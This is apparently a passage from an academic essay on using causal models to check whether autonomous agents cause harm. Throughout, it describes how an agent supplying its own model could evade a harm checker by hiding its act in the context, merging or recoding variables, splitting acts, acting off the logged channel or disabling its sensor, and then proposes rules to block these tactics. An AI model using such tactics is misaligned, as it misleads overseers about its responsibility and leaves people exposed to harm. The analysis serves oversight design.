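The two reductions concern whole variables, so they don't settle which values a variable should have. If a valve is shut by default but the model's only values for it are "half open" and "fully open", the model has no default value to serve as the alternative. Opening the valve then no longer meets the conditions for a cause.

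The modeller also chooses which values count as defaults. Gallow (2023), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, offers a rough test: a value is probably a default if it can naturally be described as "nothing happened", or as a state that will persist if left alone. In his example, a switch sends current to a lamp through either a left or a right wire. Neither position is more of a default than the other, so setting the switch to the left did not cause the lamp to light. This explains how the railway switch differs from the storeroom's timer, though they have the same equations. But the variable in the railway model is whether the engineer throws the switch, not which way the switch is set. Throwing a switch is an event, and not throwing it is a case of nothing happening. Under the conditions of the 2018 draft, her act would then be a cause of the train's arrival, and of the death of a man on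 the line beyond. The agent can use the same freedom to its advantage by describing its valve as open, a state that persists if left alone.

Model Invariance can expose some errors. The original model and Hall's recoded model, in which the clerk poisons the worker by switching on a lamp, both contain the lamp and the poisoning. They give different verdicts on whether one caused the other, so at least one model must be incorrect, but a checker can't tell which from the principle alone. Gallow rejects a model like the three-variable one for stories in which one cause forestalls another, partly because it treats the two alike when only one of them caused the effect. A checker needs the model to find out what caused what, so it can't use that reason.

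Gallow's later theory has a more modest guarantee, that adding variables to a model never overturns a finding that something was a cause. Like the modified definition for single events, this would stop an agent from avoiding a finding of breach by adding variables.

### Causation without a causal model

Halpern and Pass propose a definition of causation that also works without a causal model. The test is whether the effect would have failed to occur if the event had not happened but some true statement had still held. The cause can be any statement in the language used to describe events, including a negation, an "either … or" statement or a statement about somebody's beliefs. They prove that their definition agrees with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition on causal models if only conjunctions of primitive events may be held fixed.

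On this approach, a background act such as the opening of the valve in the storeroom case can be a cause, but only if somebody adds statements about exogenous variables to the basic language. If the agent supplies a language that covers only the worker's movements and his health, the opening of the valve again cannot count as a cause.

The choice of language also affects verdicts on the acts it does describe. Halpern and Pass show this with the rock-throwing story. "Either Suzy's rock did not hit the bottle or Billy's did not" is true, because Billy's did not. If Billy had not thrown and this statement still held, it could be that neither rock hit and the bottle survived. On their reading of counterfactuals in causal models, one such possibility is enough, so Billy's throw becomes a cause if modellers may hold "either … or" statements fixed.

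With no restriction on such statements, any true statement could be made a cause under the definition, as Halpern and Pass point out. For example, if the worker wore a blue shirt, then the statement that he wore a blue shirt or escaped poisoning is true and can be held fixed. Had he worn a white shirt while that statement still held, he would have escaped poisoning, so the blue shirt passes the central test for causing the poisoning.

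A looser language can also directly help keep the agent's act from counting as a cause. Under the formal version of their minimality condition, a statement is not a cause if a weaker statement among those one may hold fixed also passes the test. On the morning when the agent opened its valve and its colleague left hers shut, "the agent or its colleague opened a valve" is weaker than "the agent opened its valve", and the worker would have been safe if it had been false. If the language allows the weaker statement, that statement replaces the agent's act as the cause, just as the merged variable G did.

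## The view that someone other than the agent should fix the variables

The agent in the storeroom can keep its act from counting as a cause only because it supplies the variables, or the language that takes their place. An engineer would have someone else supply them. Before the agent starts work, the manufacturer, the site operator or a regulator would write a model in which the valve is an endogenous variable with the values "shut", "half open" and "fully open". After an accident, the checker would fill in what happened and test whether the valve's position was a cause.

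### Harm as a loss against a default

A rule against causing harm also has to define harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) offer a definition meant partly for autonomous systems, which they point out have no informal understanding of harm. It combines the modified definition of causation with utilities, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for the person affected.

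They first make causation contrastive. X = x rather than X = x′ is a cause of φ rather than φ′ if φ′ is incompatible with φ and setting X to x′, while holding some other variables at their actual values, makes φ′ true. AC1 and AC3 still apply. X = x is a cause of φ under the ordinary modified definition exactly when it is a contrastive cause for some choice of x′ and φ′.

They then require every model to contain an endogenous variable O for the outcome. Each value of O has a utility, and the model has a default utility. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility is below the default. If the worker's utility is 0 when poisoned and 1 otherwise, and the default is 1, then opening the valve, rather than leaving it shut, harmed the worker.

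The contrast matters in the main example, where an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit within 8 seconds. It could alert the driver, Bob, but he would have 10 seconds to react, which is too long. The car instead steers into the safety fence and injures him, though doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt.

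Suppose the model contains only the car's action and the outcome, and the default is that Bob is unhurt. If the action can only be "fence" or "do nothing", steering into the fence caused Bob's injury rather than a worse one, so it did not harm him. If "alert" is added as a third value, the verdict depends on whether Bob is right about what he would have done. A manufacturer that chose the values could therefore rule out a finding of harm by leaving out "alert".

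Beckers and colleagues reserve a variable for the outcome but not for the act, which enters their definition as an ordinary endogenous variable. A model that leaves out the valve gives no verdict on harm, just as it gave none on causation. Anyone who uses the definition in a harm constraint also has to reserve a variable for the act and fix its values.

They also need the right variables for everything else. In another example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp where rebels were about to attack and kill everyone. Beckers and colleagues share the intuition that the drone harmed the refugees. As with the storeroom's timer, a model can yield that verdict only if it has a variable for the rebels' attack.

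Someone must also choose the default against which harm is measured. Suppose a hospital's image classifier overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. His family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the classifier is the best policy overall, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and they consider it an advantage of their definition that it leaves room for such disagreement. Under a harm constraint, someone other than the agent must set the default, because an agent that sets it at "poisoned" can never count as harming the worker.

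Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that an act can cause a utility below the default without being something we would want to call a harm. For example, a doctor might give a very sick patient a good treatment when a slightly better one was available. The patient ends up below the default of full health because the doctor chose the good treatment rather than the better one. Richens and colleagues instead compare the act with a default action. The verdict here would then depend on whether the default is no treatment or the better treatment, so somebody still has to choose the default.

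### Marking decisions in the diagram

Game theorists and AI researchers have a notation that includes a place for the agent's act. In an influence diagram, or the closely related causal game, the modeller divides the endogenous variables into chance, decision and utility variables. Chance and utility variables have equations or probabilities. A decision variable has neither, and the decision-maker instead chooses a rule that selects an action based on the available information. The diagram shows decisions as squares, chance variables as circles and utilities as diamonds, with dotted arrows for information and a colour for each agent.

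Once everyone has chosen a rule, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and a checker can apply the Halpern–Pearl definitions to it. In the storeroom example, A would be a square in the agent's colour, with a dotted arrow from W if the agent could see whether the worker was inside. A checker could automatically reject any diagram in which the agent had no square.

That helps only if the right variables are marked as decisions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often assume who decides what, and that errors in these assumptions lead to mistakes in safety analysis. They propose to settle the question by experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm is an agent in this sense because it would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive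 to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example has a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches its chosen square with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns of this, it will go left.

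To capture this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second variable for its mechanism, the way it depends on the others. The mechanisms here are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. When the usual place of the cheese changes, the mouse's rule changes but the ice stays as slippery as before. So the mouse's choice is a decision and its final position is not, although both affect whether it eats. One of their algorithms uses such experiments to find which mechanisms respond to which, and a second uses the result to identify the decisions and the utilities they serve. They prove both algorithms correct under stated assumptions.

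These experiments differ from the interventions in the Halpern–Pearl definitions, because setting the mouse's position by hand in a single trial gives it no chance to adapt. An experimenter has to change the ice or the cheese for many trials, or inform the mouse of the change in some other way, before the mouse settles on a rule.

The method has two limits for a harm constraint, the first of which concerns systems that no longer learn. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent, though they do count the thermostat together with its designers. Similarly, for most systems trained by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent but usually not the finished system, because its behaviour is frozen. If the controller of the storeroom valve is such a system, a constraint that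 applied only to agents in this sense would cover its training process but not the controller itself. The Halpern–Pearl definitions don't require an act to be a decision, so a regulator can still make the valve an endogenous variable.

The second limit is that the experimenter must already know how to measure and set each variable. The algorithms sort a given list of variables into kinds, but they cannot add a valve that is missing from the list.

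### Harm in the agent's own model

One could also let the agent keep its own variables and judge it by what it believed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define harm relative to an AI system's internal model. They assume that the system behaves as if it used a causal model to choose the decision with the highest expected utility, but don't claim that anything inside it resembles one. An outside observer sees the system's decisions and their results but not the model.

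Let Y be 1 if things turn out well and 0 if they turn out badly. The harm of a decision d, compared with a baseline decision d₀, is the expected value of max{0, Y under d₀ − Y under d}, calculated in the system's own model. This equals the probability the system assigns to d turning out badly when d₀ would have turned out well, counting both together as a joint probability.

To connect this with observation, Bellot and colleagues assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts how often each result follows each decision. Even then, the observer cannot calculate the harm exactly, because nobody sees what both decisions would have done in the same case. If a is the frequency of good results under d and b is the frequency under d₀, their theorem, as printed, puts the harm between max{0, a + b − 1} and min{a, b}.

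This cannot be right for harm as they define it. If both decisions always turn out well, a and b are both 1 and the formula gives a harm of 1, although neither decision hurts anybody. The printed limits are those for the probability that both decisions would turn out well. The same kind of reasoning, applied to their definition, gives

max{0, b − a} ≤ harm ≤ min{b, 1 − a}.

In every harmful case, d goes badly and d₀ would have gone well. The fraction of harmful cases therefore can't exceed the fraction in which d goes badly or the fraction in which d₀ would have gone well, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit is b − a, because d₀ would have gone well in a fraction b of cases and d goes well in only a fraction a.

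Suppose the worker is unharmed on 60% of mornings when the agent opens the valve and on 90% when it leaves the valve shut. An observer can then infer that the system puts the harm of opening the valve between 0.3 and 0.4. If the worker is always safe with the valve shut, the observer can infer that the figure is exactly 0.4. If he is unharmed on half the mornings either way, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It is 0 if the system believes that the valve makes no difference, and 0.5 if it believes that opening the valve poisons him on every morning when he would otherwise have been safe and protects him on all the others.

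An observer can learn much less about fairness. Bellot and colleagues ask how much the system believes a person's expected utility would change if the person had belonged to another group. The answers consistent with the system's behaviour always form a range of width 1 that includes 0, so behaviour alone never shows that the system intends to be unfair or that it is close to being fair.

Predicting what the system will do in new circumstances is also hard. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the result. They construct two models that agree on everything anyone has observed. If a second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level, the first model gives the treatments success rates of 20% and 80%, and the second gives 80% and 40%. The observer cannot tell which treatment the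 system will prefer. If the system learns that something has changed but not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision from its past behaviour.

These theorems assume that the system's model has the same variables as the observer's, including the decision and its result. The agent in the storeroom violates this assumption when it submits H = W. A system whose internal model left out the valve, or the worker's health, would not be grounded in those variables, and the limits would not apply to it. It could poison people while its own model contained no harm. Harm in the agent's own model therefore bears on whether the agent knew what it was doing, and a harm constraint that relied on that model would excuse an agent because its model was poor.

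### Variables from a specification

Most engineers take the variables from a description of the system made before anything goes wrong. Software is the easiest case, because a program already has variables and its specification defines what counts as an error. Halpern cites a 2012 paper by Beer and colleagues as an example of using causal models to find the causes of software errors.

Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, extend the idea to systems that include people and companies. They say that the models must contain human actions, and also machine actions if the aim is to design accountable systems. They turn definitions of accountability from political science into patterns of arrows in a causal model. In a common pattern, a path runs from an agent's action to its effect, possibly through something in between, such as a car's power steering. If the rule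 is that the driver is always accountable for what the car does, a model without the driver violates it, and the engineer has to change the design or the rule.

Kacianka and Pretschner model the 2018 crash in which an autonomous Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Their endogenous variables include Uber, Volvo (which built the chassis) and the safety driver. Each gets its value from its own exogenous variable, an arrangement they chose so that the parties could count as causes.

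They compare three designs for the car. In the first, the driver can take over at any time. In the second, the car's software can override her, and in the third, she has no influence. Under the third design she cannot be a cause of the crash, and it is clearer who is accountable. They remark that the other two designs might be attractive in practice because, with a human in the loop, the technical system can make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable. Whoever fixes the variables in place of the agent may also have an interest in the verdict.

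An outsider without such an interest can still leave out the agent's action. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, study why simulated cars crash. A neural network steers each car along a track with obstacles. Their causal model has one variable for each obstacle (present or removed) and one for the outcome (the same crash or not). They run the simulator to find the outcome for any set of obstacles. They treat the network as a black box and give it no variable.

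They look for a necessary explanation, the smallest set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash, with no part of the set enough by itself. In one scene the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does. (Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but that is not informative.)

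Their program first tries 50 random removals and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. It then removes the most responsible obstacles until the crash disappears. They tested it in two simulators on scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles, with 100 failing scenes for each kind of track. On average, it always needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search. With 19 obstacles, it needed 161 runs instead of 402 on one kind of track, and 713 instead of 799 on another.

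This is useful to an engineer who wants to reproduce or avoid a crash, but the answer to "what caused the crash?" always lists obstacles and never the steering. The model has the same gap as the one that put the open valve in the context, even though Yaacov and colleagues chose the variables themselves and had no reason to protect the network.

### Variables from a signed record

A log can supply variables that no designer listed one by one. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for identifying which members of a group of AI programs, robots and people caused an accident. Every message between them includes its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on, the change in the world its author intends, and a digital signature. The system seals the messages into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

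The operator declares which outcome to investigate, such as a robot coming too close to a person. The program follows the citations back from that outcome, and every message it reaches becomes a variable with the values "present" and "absent". A missing message, such as a supervisor's order to halt, also gets a variable if a registered duty required it. In the hospital story, a register like this would give a variable to the omission by Billy's own doctor but not to the omissions by the other 99.

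Du and Chen's program then takes three steps:

- It discards every message whose intended effect never reached the outcome.
- It tests the remaining messages and omissions under the modified definition and gives each cause a degree of responsibility.
- It runs the events again with the proposed cause changed and the frozen variables at their actual values. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a margin set in advance.

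The replay tests the causal claim against the system itself, not only against the equations. It is exact only if the components behave identically every time. If an outside company hosts the AI models, the program has to repeat the replay and estimate the change in risk. The final verdict treats causing an outcome and breaching a duty as separate questions, and a party is culpable only if it did both.

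In one experiment, language models acting as a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. Du and Chen measured each method's total error in assigning responsibility. Asking a language model to read the log and name the culprit gave an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.159 without access to the correct answers, and 0.408 when Du and Chen removed the duties from the analysis.

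In a second experiment, Du and Chen simulated robot accidents with structures based on 42 public accident reports. Audita made no errors, while three versions of the language-model judge had average errors between 0.30 and 0.34. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody and the judges always named someone, though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita's perfect score is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Du and Chen planted the causes themselves and defined correct answers by the same kind of analysis that Audita performs. They have not yet tested Audita on physical robots.

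The signatures show which small acts belong to the same agent, a record the checker lacked in the infusion pump case. Du and Chen merge messages by one author that together form a cause, so an author cannot lower its degree of responsibility by sending many messages instead of one.

| Work | Variables | Who chose them | Can the machine's own act be a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kacianka and Pretschner | The companies, the driver, the software, the brake, the car's path, the collision | The researchers | Yes |
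| Yaacov and colleagues | The obstacles and the outcome | The researchers | No |
| Du and Chen | Signed messages, omitted duties and the outcome | Whoever designs the log, registers the duties and declares the outcome | Yes, if it is in the record |

### Acts outside the record

Under the last row, an agent can still escape some blame. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the recorded channel, Audita failed to detect a total responsibility of 0.157, though it never blamed anyone too much in 1,200 runs. An agent that opens a valve by hand, or makes an arrangement in a channel nobody logs, may therefore escape blame, but the blame does not shift to others.

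Agents also write part of the record. The program finds messages only by following citations, so an agent can keep an accomplice's message out of the analysis by acting on it without citing it, unless another chain of citations leads to it. The register of duties matters even more. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard for a breach, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must state its standard.

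Kacianka and Pretschner recommend using the causal model to decide which data a system does not need to store, which saves money and protects privacy. But if the model wrongly omits an influence, the log will omit it too, and investigators will have no data that could reveal the mistake.

### Review of the model by others

Halpern notes that the choice of variables may depend on which variables the modeller is aware of. Designers also merge variables, which can easily go wrong, as the equations for the Uber crash show. Let U = 1 if Uber influences the car's software or its emergency brake, V = 1 if Volvo has enabled the brake, and D = 1 if the driver tries to change the car's path. In the design where the driver can take over, the software changes the path if and only if U = 1. The brake acts if and only if U = 0 and V = 1. The pedestrian survives if the software, the brake or the driver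 acts.

According to Volvo, the brake would have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off to test its own software. The equations can't represent this, because switching off the brake requires U = 1, and then the software also changes the car's path and the pedestrian survives. In them, the crash can happen only if U, V and D are all 0, which means Volvo never enabled its brake. Setting V to 1 would then have saved her, which makes Volvo a but-for cause.

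Giving Uber two variables, one for the software and one for the brake, removes the problem. With Volvo's brake enabled, Uber's switching it off is then a but-for cause, and Volvo's act is not a cause. Kacianka and Pretschner call their example highly simplified, and they had no motive to accuse Volvo. An independent reader who tried to enter the known facts into the model would have found the problem in a few minutes.

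They hold that designers must make important design decisions explicit, communicate them and discuss them, rather than leave them hidden deep within a system. They value causal models partly because a precise model "enable[s] a discussion and review" of what a system's makers mean by accountability. This is in effect a call for peer review of causal models. Such a review would answer the complaint that an agent checking itself has no opponent, and it could happen before the agent acts, when there is still time to change the model.

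Reviewers can assess only the acts that somebody has thought of. A controller with one valve has few possible acts, but an agent that can write programs, send messages and give people instructions has many more. It could poison the worker by switching off a gas alarm, for example, or by persuading its colleague to open her valve. Kacianka and Pretschner concede that defining the "something else" an agent could have done will be tricky even for ordinary systems.

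A designer can reserve a single variable for whatever the agent does, with "nothing" among its values, so that the checker always has an act to test. The equation for the harm is harder to write because it would have to cover acts that nobody foresaw. Replaying the events in a simulator avoids the need for an equation because the simulator supplies the outcome, as it does in Yaacov and colleagues' experiments. The checker would run the morning again without the agent and see whether the worker is still poisoned. This requires a simulator that includes the alarm, the colleague and both valves, and somebody has to decide what to include.

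## Which rules block which manoeuvre

The four views suggest seven rules that a checker could apply when an agent supplies the causal model:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Refraining | The agent's choice is an endogenous variable, and one of its values means that the agent refrains |
| Undetermined | If the model has no variable for the act, the checker returns "undetermined", which does not count as a pass |
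| Own variable | Each choice has its own variable, unmixed with other agents' acts |
| Parts | An act breaches the constraint even if it is only part of a cause |
| Extension | A modeller adds variables only by conservative extension, and each one matches a recorded event or a feasible intervention |
| Ordering | The agent does not set the normality ordering |
| Agreement | A verdict counts only if it holds in every model of a stated class |

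### Seven rules against six manoeuvres

To compare the rules, start with a checker that follows none of them. It uses the modified definition, tests only single events and accepts the agent's normality ordering. It reports a pass unless it finds that one of the agent's acts caused the harm. It then receives six models from the earlier sections:

- **Context:** the position of the valve is an exogenous variable.
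- **Trimmed values:** the valve can be fully or half open, but not shut.
- **Merged release:** one variable covers the agent's valve and its colleague's.
- **Recoding:** the agreement between valve and lamp replaces the valve, in the version that no intervention refutes.
- **Doses:** any two of three doses are lethal, and the agent sends a separate command for each.
- **Ordering:** the model is complete, but the agent ranks a shut valve as less normal than what happened.

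The agent did cause the harm in all six cases, so a pass is always an error.

The checker also needs a log of everyone's acts and the state of the equipment to detect when a model leaves something out, and the agent must not be able to alter this log. Du and Chen tried the same forgeries on their signed record and on an unsigned copy of it. The forgeries did not change any verdict based on the signed record, but with the unsigned copy they led the system to blame an innocent party in all 450 trials. Signatures cannot stop somebody from deleting entries, but when entries are missing the system reports a range for each party's responsibility, and the range contained the true value in every test. All these incidents were simulated.

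The agreement rule uses a class of models containing the agent's model and every conservative extension of it that adds variables for logged events, as long as no two variables are logically related. If the models disagree, the checker returns "undetermined".

The next table shows what the checker reports when it follows one rule and no others.

| Rule used alone | Context | Trimmed values | Merged release | Recoding | Doses | Ordering |
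|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refraining | Breach | Breach | Pass | Breach | Pass | Pass |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Pass | Undetermined | Undetermined | Pass | Pass |
| Own variable | Pass | Pass | Breach | Breach | Pass | Pass |
| Parts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Breach | Pass |
| Extension | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ordering | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Breach |
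| Agreement | Undetermined | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The refraining rule does not block the merged release. The merged variable is 0 when nobody, including the agent, releases gas, so the model complies with the rule. The checker finds that the release caused the poisoning but cannot attribute the release to the agent. The rule does block the recoding. Neither value of the agreement variable means that the valve is shut, since the valve and the lamp also agree when both are on. The agent therefore has to restore a variable for the valve, and opening the valve is then a but-for cause.

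The undetermined rule fails on the trimmed values, because the model has a variable for the valve and the checker finds that it made no difference. Where the rule works, it only withholds a pass. In the recoding, for example, the checker still reports that the clerk poisoned the worker. The rule resembles the legal doctrine of wilful blindness. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes this doctrine, which concerns someone who refuses to acknowledge a fact that would incriminate them. American state agencies have used it to prosecute company officers for environmental offences by treating their wilful blindness as knowledge.

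The own-variable rule does not block putting the valve in the context, because an exogenous variable can still be the agent's own. The parts rule does not block the self-serving ordering, which excludes every situation that could show the act to be a cause or part of one. The ordering rule does not block the manoeuvre with the doses, where normality plays no role. The agreement rule does not block trimming the values, because a conservative extension can add variables but cannot add values to an existing variable, so every model in the class gives the same wrong answer. When the valve is in the context, the agreement rule only withholds a pass, because the agent's model gives a pass and the extension with a variable for the logged opening gives a breach.

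The extension rule blocks none of the six manoeuvres because it restricts only what a modeller adds. The recoding comes closest to an addition, since a modeller can start with the lamp, the light and the poisoning and then add the agreement variable. The rule still allows it, because the result is a conservative extension and an inspector can set the new variable by working the valve.

### The smallest sufficient set

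Only the refraining rule blocks the trimmed values, only the parts rule blocks the doses, and only the ordering rule blocks the self-serving ordering. None of these three rules blocks the merged release, so blocking every manoeuvre takes at least four rules. The fourth can be the own-variable rule or the undetermined rule.

The own-variable rule is the better choice because with it the checker finds a breach in all six cases. With the undetermined rule, the merged release remains undetermined. That may be enough before the agent acts, if the agent needs a pass to proceed, but not for a court that has to decide who pays the worker.

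### What the four rules miss

An agent can obey the refraining, own-variable, parts and ordering rules and still avoid a breach by putting the cracked pipe into the context, or by leaving out the timer that would have opened a second valve. In both models, the agent's act has its own variable with a value for refraining, but the act makes no difference to the poisoning.

The agreement rule helps here if the log records the crack and the timer. Adding the crack to the model makes the agent's act part of a cause, and adding the timer makes the act a cause. The models then give different verdicts, so the checker returns "undetermined" and a person has to review the case. Automatically accepting the larger model's verdict would be risky, as the hiker and boulder example showed.

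A reviewer does not need to try every extension. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that added variables change verdicts only if they change the "topology" of the model, the paths of influence between its variables. Adding a variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire creates no new path. In the rock-throwing story, the variables for the two hits create a third path to the shattering, which runs from Suzy's throw through her hit and then Billy's hit. They offer the claim about topology as an intuition and say that somebody should work out the exact mathematical conditions.

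The agent can also invent an order of events. If it and its colleague both open their valves, it can add variables that represent her gas as reaching the worker first, and its own act is then no longer part of a cause. The current extension rule allows this because the interventions are feasible, as a fan could keep either valve's gas away from the worker. To prevent it, the rule has to require a recorded event, such as a gas sensor reading, for any added variable that changes the verdict.

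Sometimes the record must include a rule's wording as well as the events. Halpern discusses an example by Clark Glymour and colleagues in which five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay at the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all disagree with the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so all five go.

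Suppose somebody gets hurt on the round-up, and the agent was the third voter. In a model that contains only the votes and the outcome, the agent's vote to stay is part of a cause. If the second voter had voted to stay, the first would have been alone against four, and the group would still have gone. If the agent had then voted to go, an ordinary majority would have decided to stay. When the model also has a variable for each clause of the voting rule, the agent's vote is no longer part of a cause. But Halpern gives another wording of the rule that produces the same outcome for every combination of votes, and if the added variables follow the clauses of that wording, the agent's vote remains part of a cause. Halpern's own verdicts use the updated definition, and the modified one gives corresponding results. Choosing between the two models with added variables requires knowing which rule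 the ranch actually had.

The refraining rule also has a gap, because refraining is not always the harmless option. In the case of the car and the safety fence, a model with only the values "fence" and "do nothing" satisfies the rule but leaves out "alert", and the agreement rule cannot add it. Someone other than the agent has to list the acts that were available to the agent.

### Choices fixed by earlier choices

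Suppose that at eight o'clock the agent programs the valve to open at nine and then deletes the password. At nine it can truthfully say that it cannot keep the valve shut. A single variable for "the agent's choice at nine" would have no feasible value for refraining. The solution is to index choices by time. Let P = 1 if the agent programs the valve at eight, and A = 1 if the valve opens at nine:

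- P = UP
- A = P
- H = A ∧ W

Setting P to 0 leaves the worker unharmed, so the programming is a but-for cause. If the agent also presses the "open" button at nine, either act alone would have been enough to harm the worker, and each is part of a cause.

A single variable with the values "never", "at eight" and "at nine" would not always work instead. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a careless camper whose plans for June depend on whether there is a fire in May. If one variable records whether there is no fire, a fire in May or a fire in June, the equations have a solution, but they imply that setting the forest alight in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. A single variable for the agent's choices has the same problem if the agent's first act affects something that the second depends on. For example, the smell of gas at eight might bring the worker into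 the room, and the agent might open a second valve at nine only if the worker is there.

Time indexes also cover cases where an agent makes itself ignorant. Suppose an agent switches off its gas sensor an hour before a leak that poisons someone, and it would have shut the main valve if it had detected the leak. In a model that starts with the leak, the agent had no information to act on. If the model includes the earlier choice, switching off the sensor is a but-for cause of the poisoning.

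Indexing every choice makes models larger, which is a bigger problem for some checkers than others. Du and Chen's checker searches all possible causes of an incident, and its computing time doubles with each added candidate and reaches one second at about eight candidates. Ibrahim and colleagues' checker tests only a named act and could handle a long sequence of choices.

### Random devices

An agent could also leave the valve to chance. Let R = 1 if it starts a device that opens the valve with a probability of 1 in 100, and let N be an exogenous variable that is 1 if the device would open the valve when started. Then A = R ∧ N and H = A ∧ W. On a morning when N = 1 and the worker is inside, setting R to 0 saves him, so starting the device is a but-for cause. The refraining rule requires the agent to include R, because starting the device was its choice, so it cannot write A = N and blame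 chance.

The difficulty comes before the event, when nobody knows the value of N. Halpern and Hitchcock note that assigning probabilities to the contexts lets one speak of the probability that one event causes another. If the worker is always inside, the probability that starting the device will cause a poisoning is 1%. A constraint that allows any probability below 5% would then permit the agent to start the device on each of 1,000 mornings, although the probability of at least one poisoning over that period is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%.

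As with the doses, the agent can divide one plan into many small acts. If it installed the device once to run for 1,000 mornings, the checker should test the installation, which carries the 99.996% risk. If the agent really decides afresh each morning, it makes 1,000 choices at different times, and the constraint needs to limit their combined risk.

### Delegated acts

Let I = 1 if the agent instructs a contractor to open the valve, and C = 1 if he opens it:

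- I = UI
- C = I ∧ UC
- H = C ∧ W

Here UC = 1 means he is willing to comply. He does comply that morning, so the instruction and the opening are both but-for causes, and the own-variable rule keeps them as separate variables. If the agent instructs three contractors and any two could do the job, the equations are the same as for the doses, so the parts rule is necessary too.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* distinguishes factual causation, which the Halpern–Pearl definitions are meant to capture, from legal causation, which determines whether somebody can be held responsible. In negligence cases, an agent who creates a situation is not the legal cause of a harm if another person voluntarily exploits that situation. If a harm constraint adopted this exception without limits, an agent could always avoid a breach by finding somebody else willing to do the harm.

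The exception should therefore cover people who exploit a situation but not those who carry out an instruction. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged roughly this way, giving whoever ordered the hacking a higher causal rating than whoever carried it out. Du and Chen's system similarly marks a party that faithfully passes on someone else's command as a conduit.

The instruction needs a time index if the agent could have withdrawn it. The agent's failure to withdraw it is then a later choice, and the worker might have been safe if the agent had called the contractor back.

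### Omissions

Suppose that a pipe cracks and the agent could save a worker by shutting the main valve, but does nothing. The refraining rule as stated does not help, because doing nothing is already refraining. The agent could submit a variable with the values "do nothing" and "open the valve further", which obeys the rule, and pass. For omissions, the variable needs a value for the act that the agent left undone, which here is shutting the valve.

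Unlike splitting the doses, splitting an omission does not help the agent. Each of the 20 minutes gets its own variable, which is 1 if the agent shuts the valve in that minute and 0 if not. The worker is poisoned only if all 20 variables are 0, so changing any one of them to 1 saves him. Each of the 20 omissions is therefore a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1.

Anyone else who could have reached the valve is also a but-for cause, like the 99 doctors who were not assigned to Billy. A register of duties can separate the agent from the passers-by. Du and Chen tested such a register on 74 simulated accidents in which a moving machine strikes a worker during maintenance because nobody sent the required order to halt. Their system blamed only the missing order. Language models that read the log blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt's list of candidates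 included the party who had failed to act.

| Case | What the checker must test | Does the choice need a time index? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choice | The choice that removed the later alternatives | Always |
| Random device | Starting or installing the device | If the agent renews it or could stop it |
| Delegated act | The instruction | If the agent could have withdrawn it |
| Omission | The failure to do a required act | If an earlier choice made the act impossible or unlikely |

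### What the rules do to the electricity supplier

The supplier whose power the burglar used illustrates a drawback of these rules. The refraining rule requires the power supply to be an endogenous variable that can take the value "off", which makes the supplier a but-for cause of every crime in the town. If the supplier leaves the supply out of the model, it does not get a pass under the undetermined rule after any crime. In a town with two suppliers, either of which could power the drill alone, neither supply is a but-for cause, but each is part of a cause, so the problem remains under the parts rule.

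Neither the agreement rule nor any refinement of the model helps here, because a but-for cause remains a cause in every conservative extension. Halpern proved that added variables can always replace the stricter requirement (b) in the updated definition, but he notes that nobody has proved the same for normality. He suspects that there may be examples where "no number of extra variables" will help. The electricity supplier is such an example, and so is the oxygen in a fire. As long as the supply stays an endogenous variable that can take the value "off", no added variable can stop the supplier from counting as a cause, but a normality ordering can.

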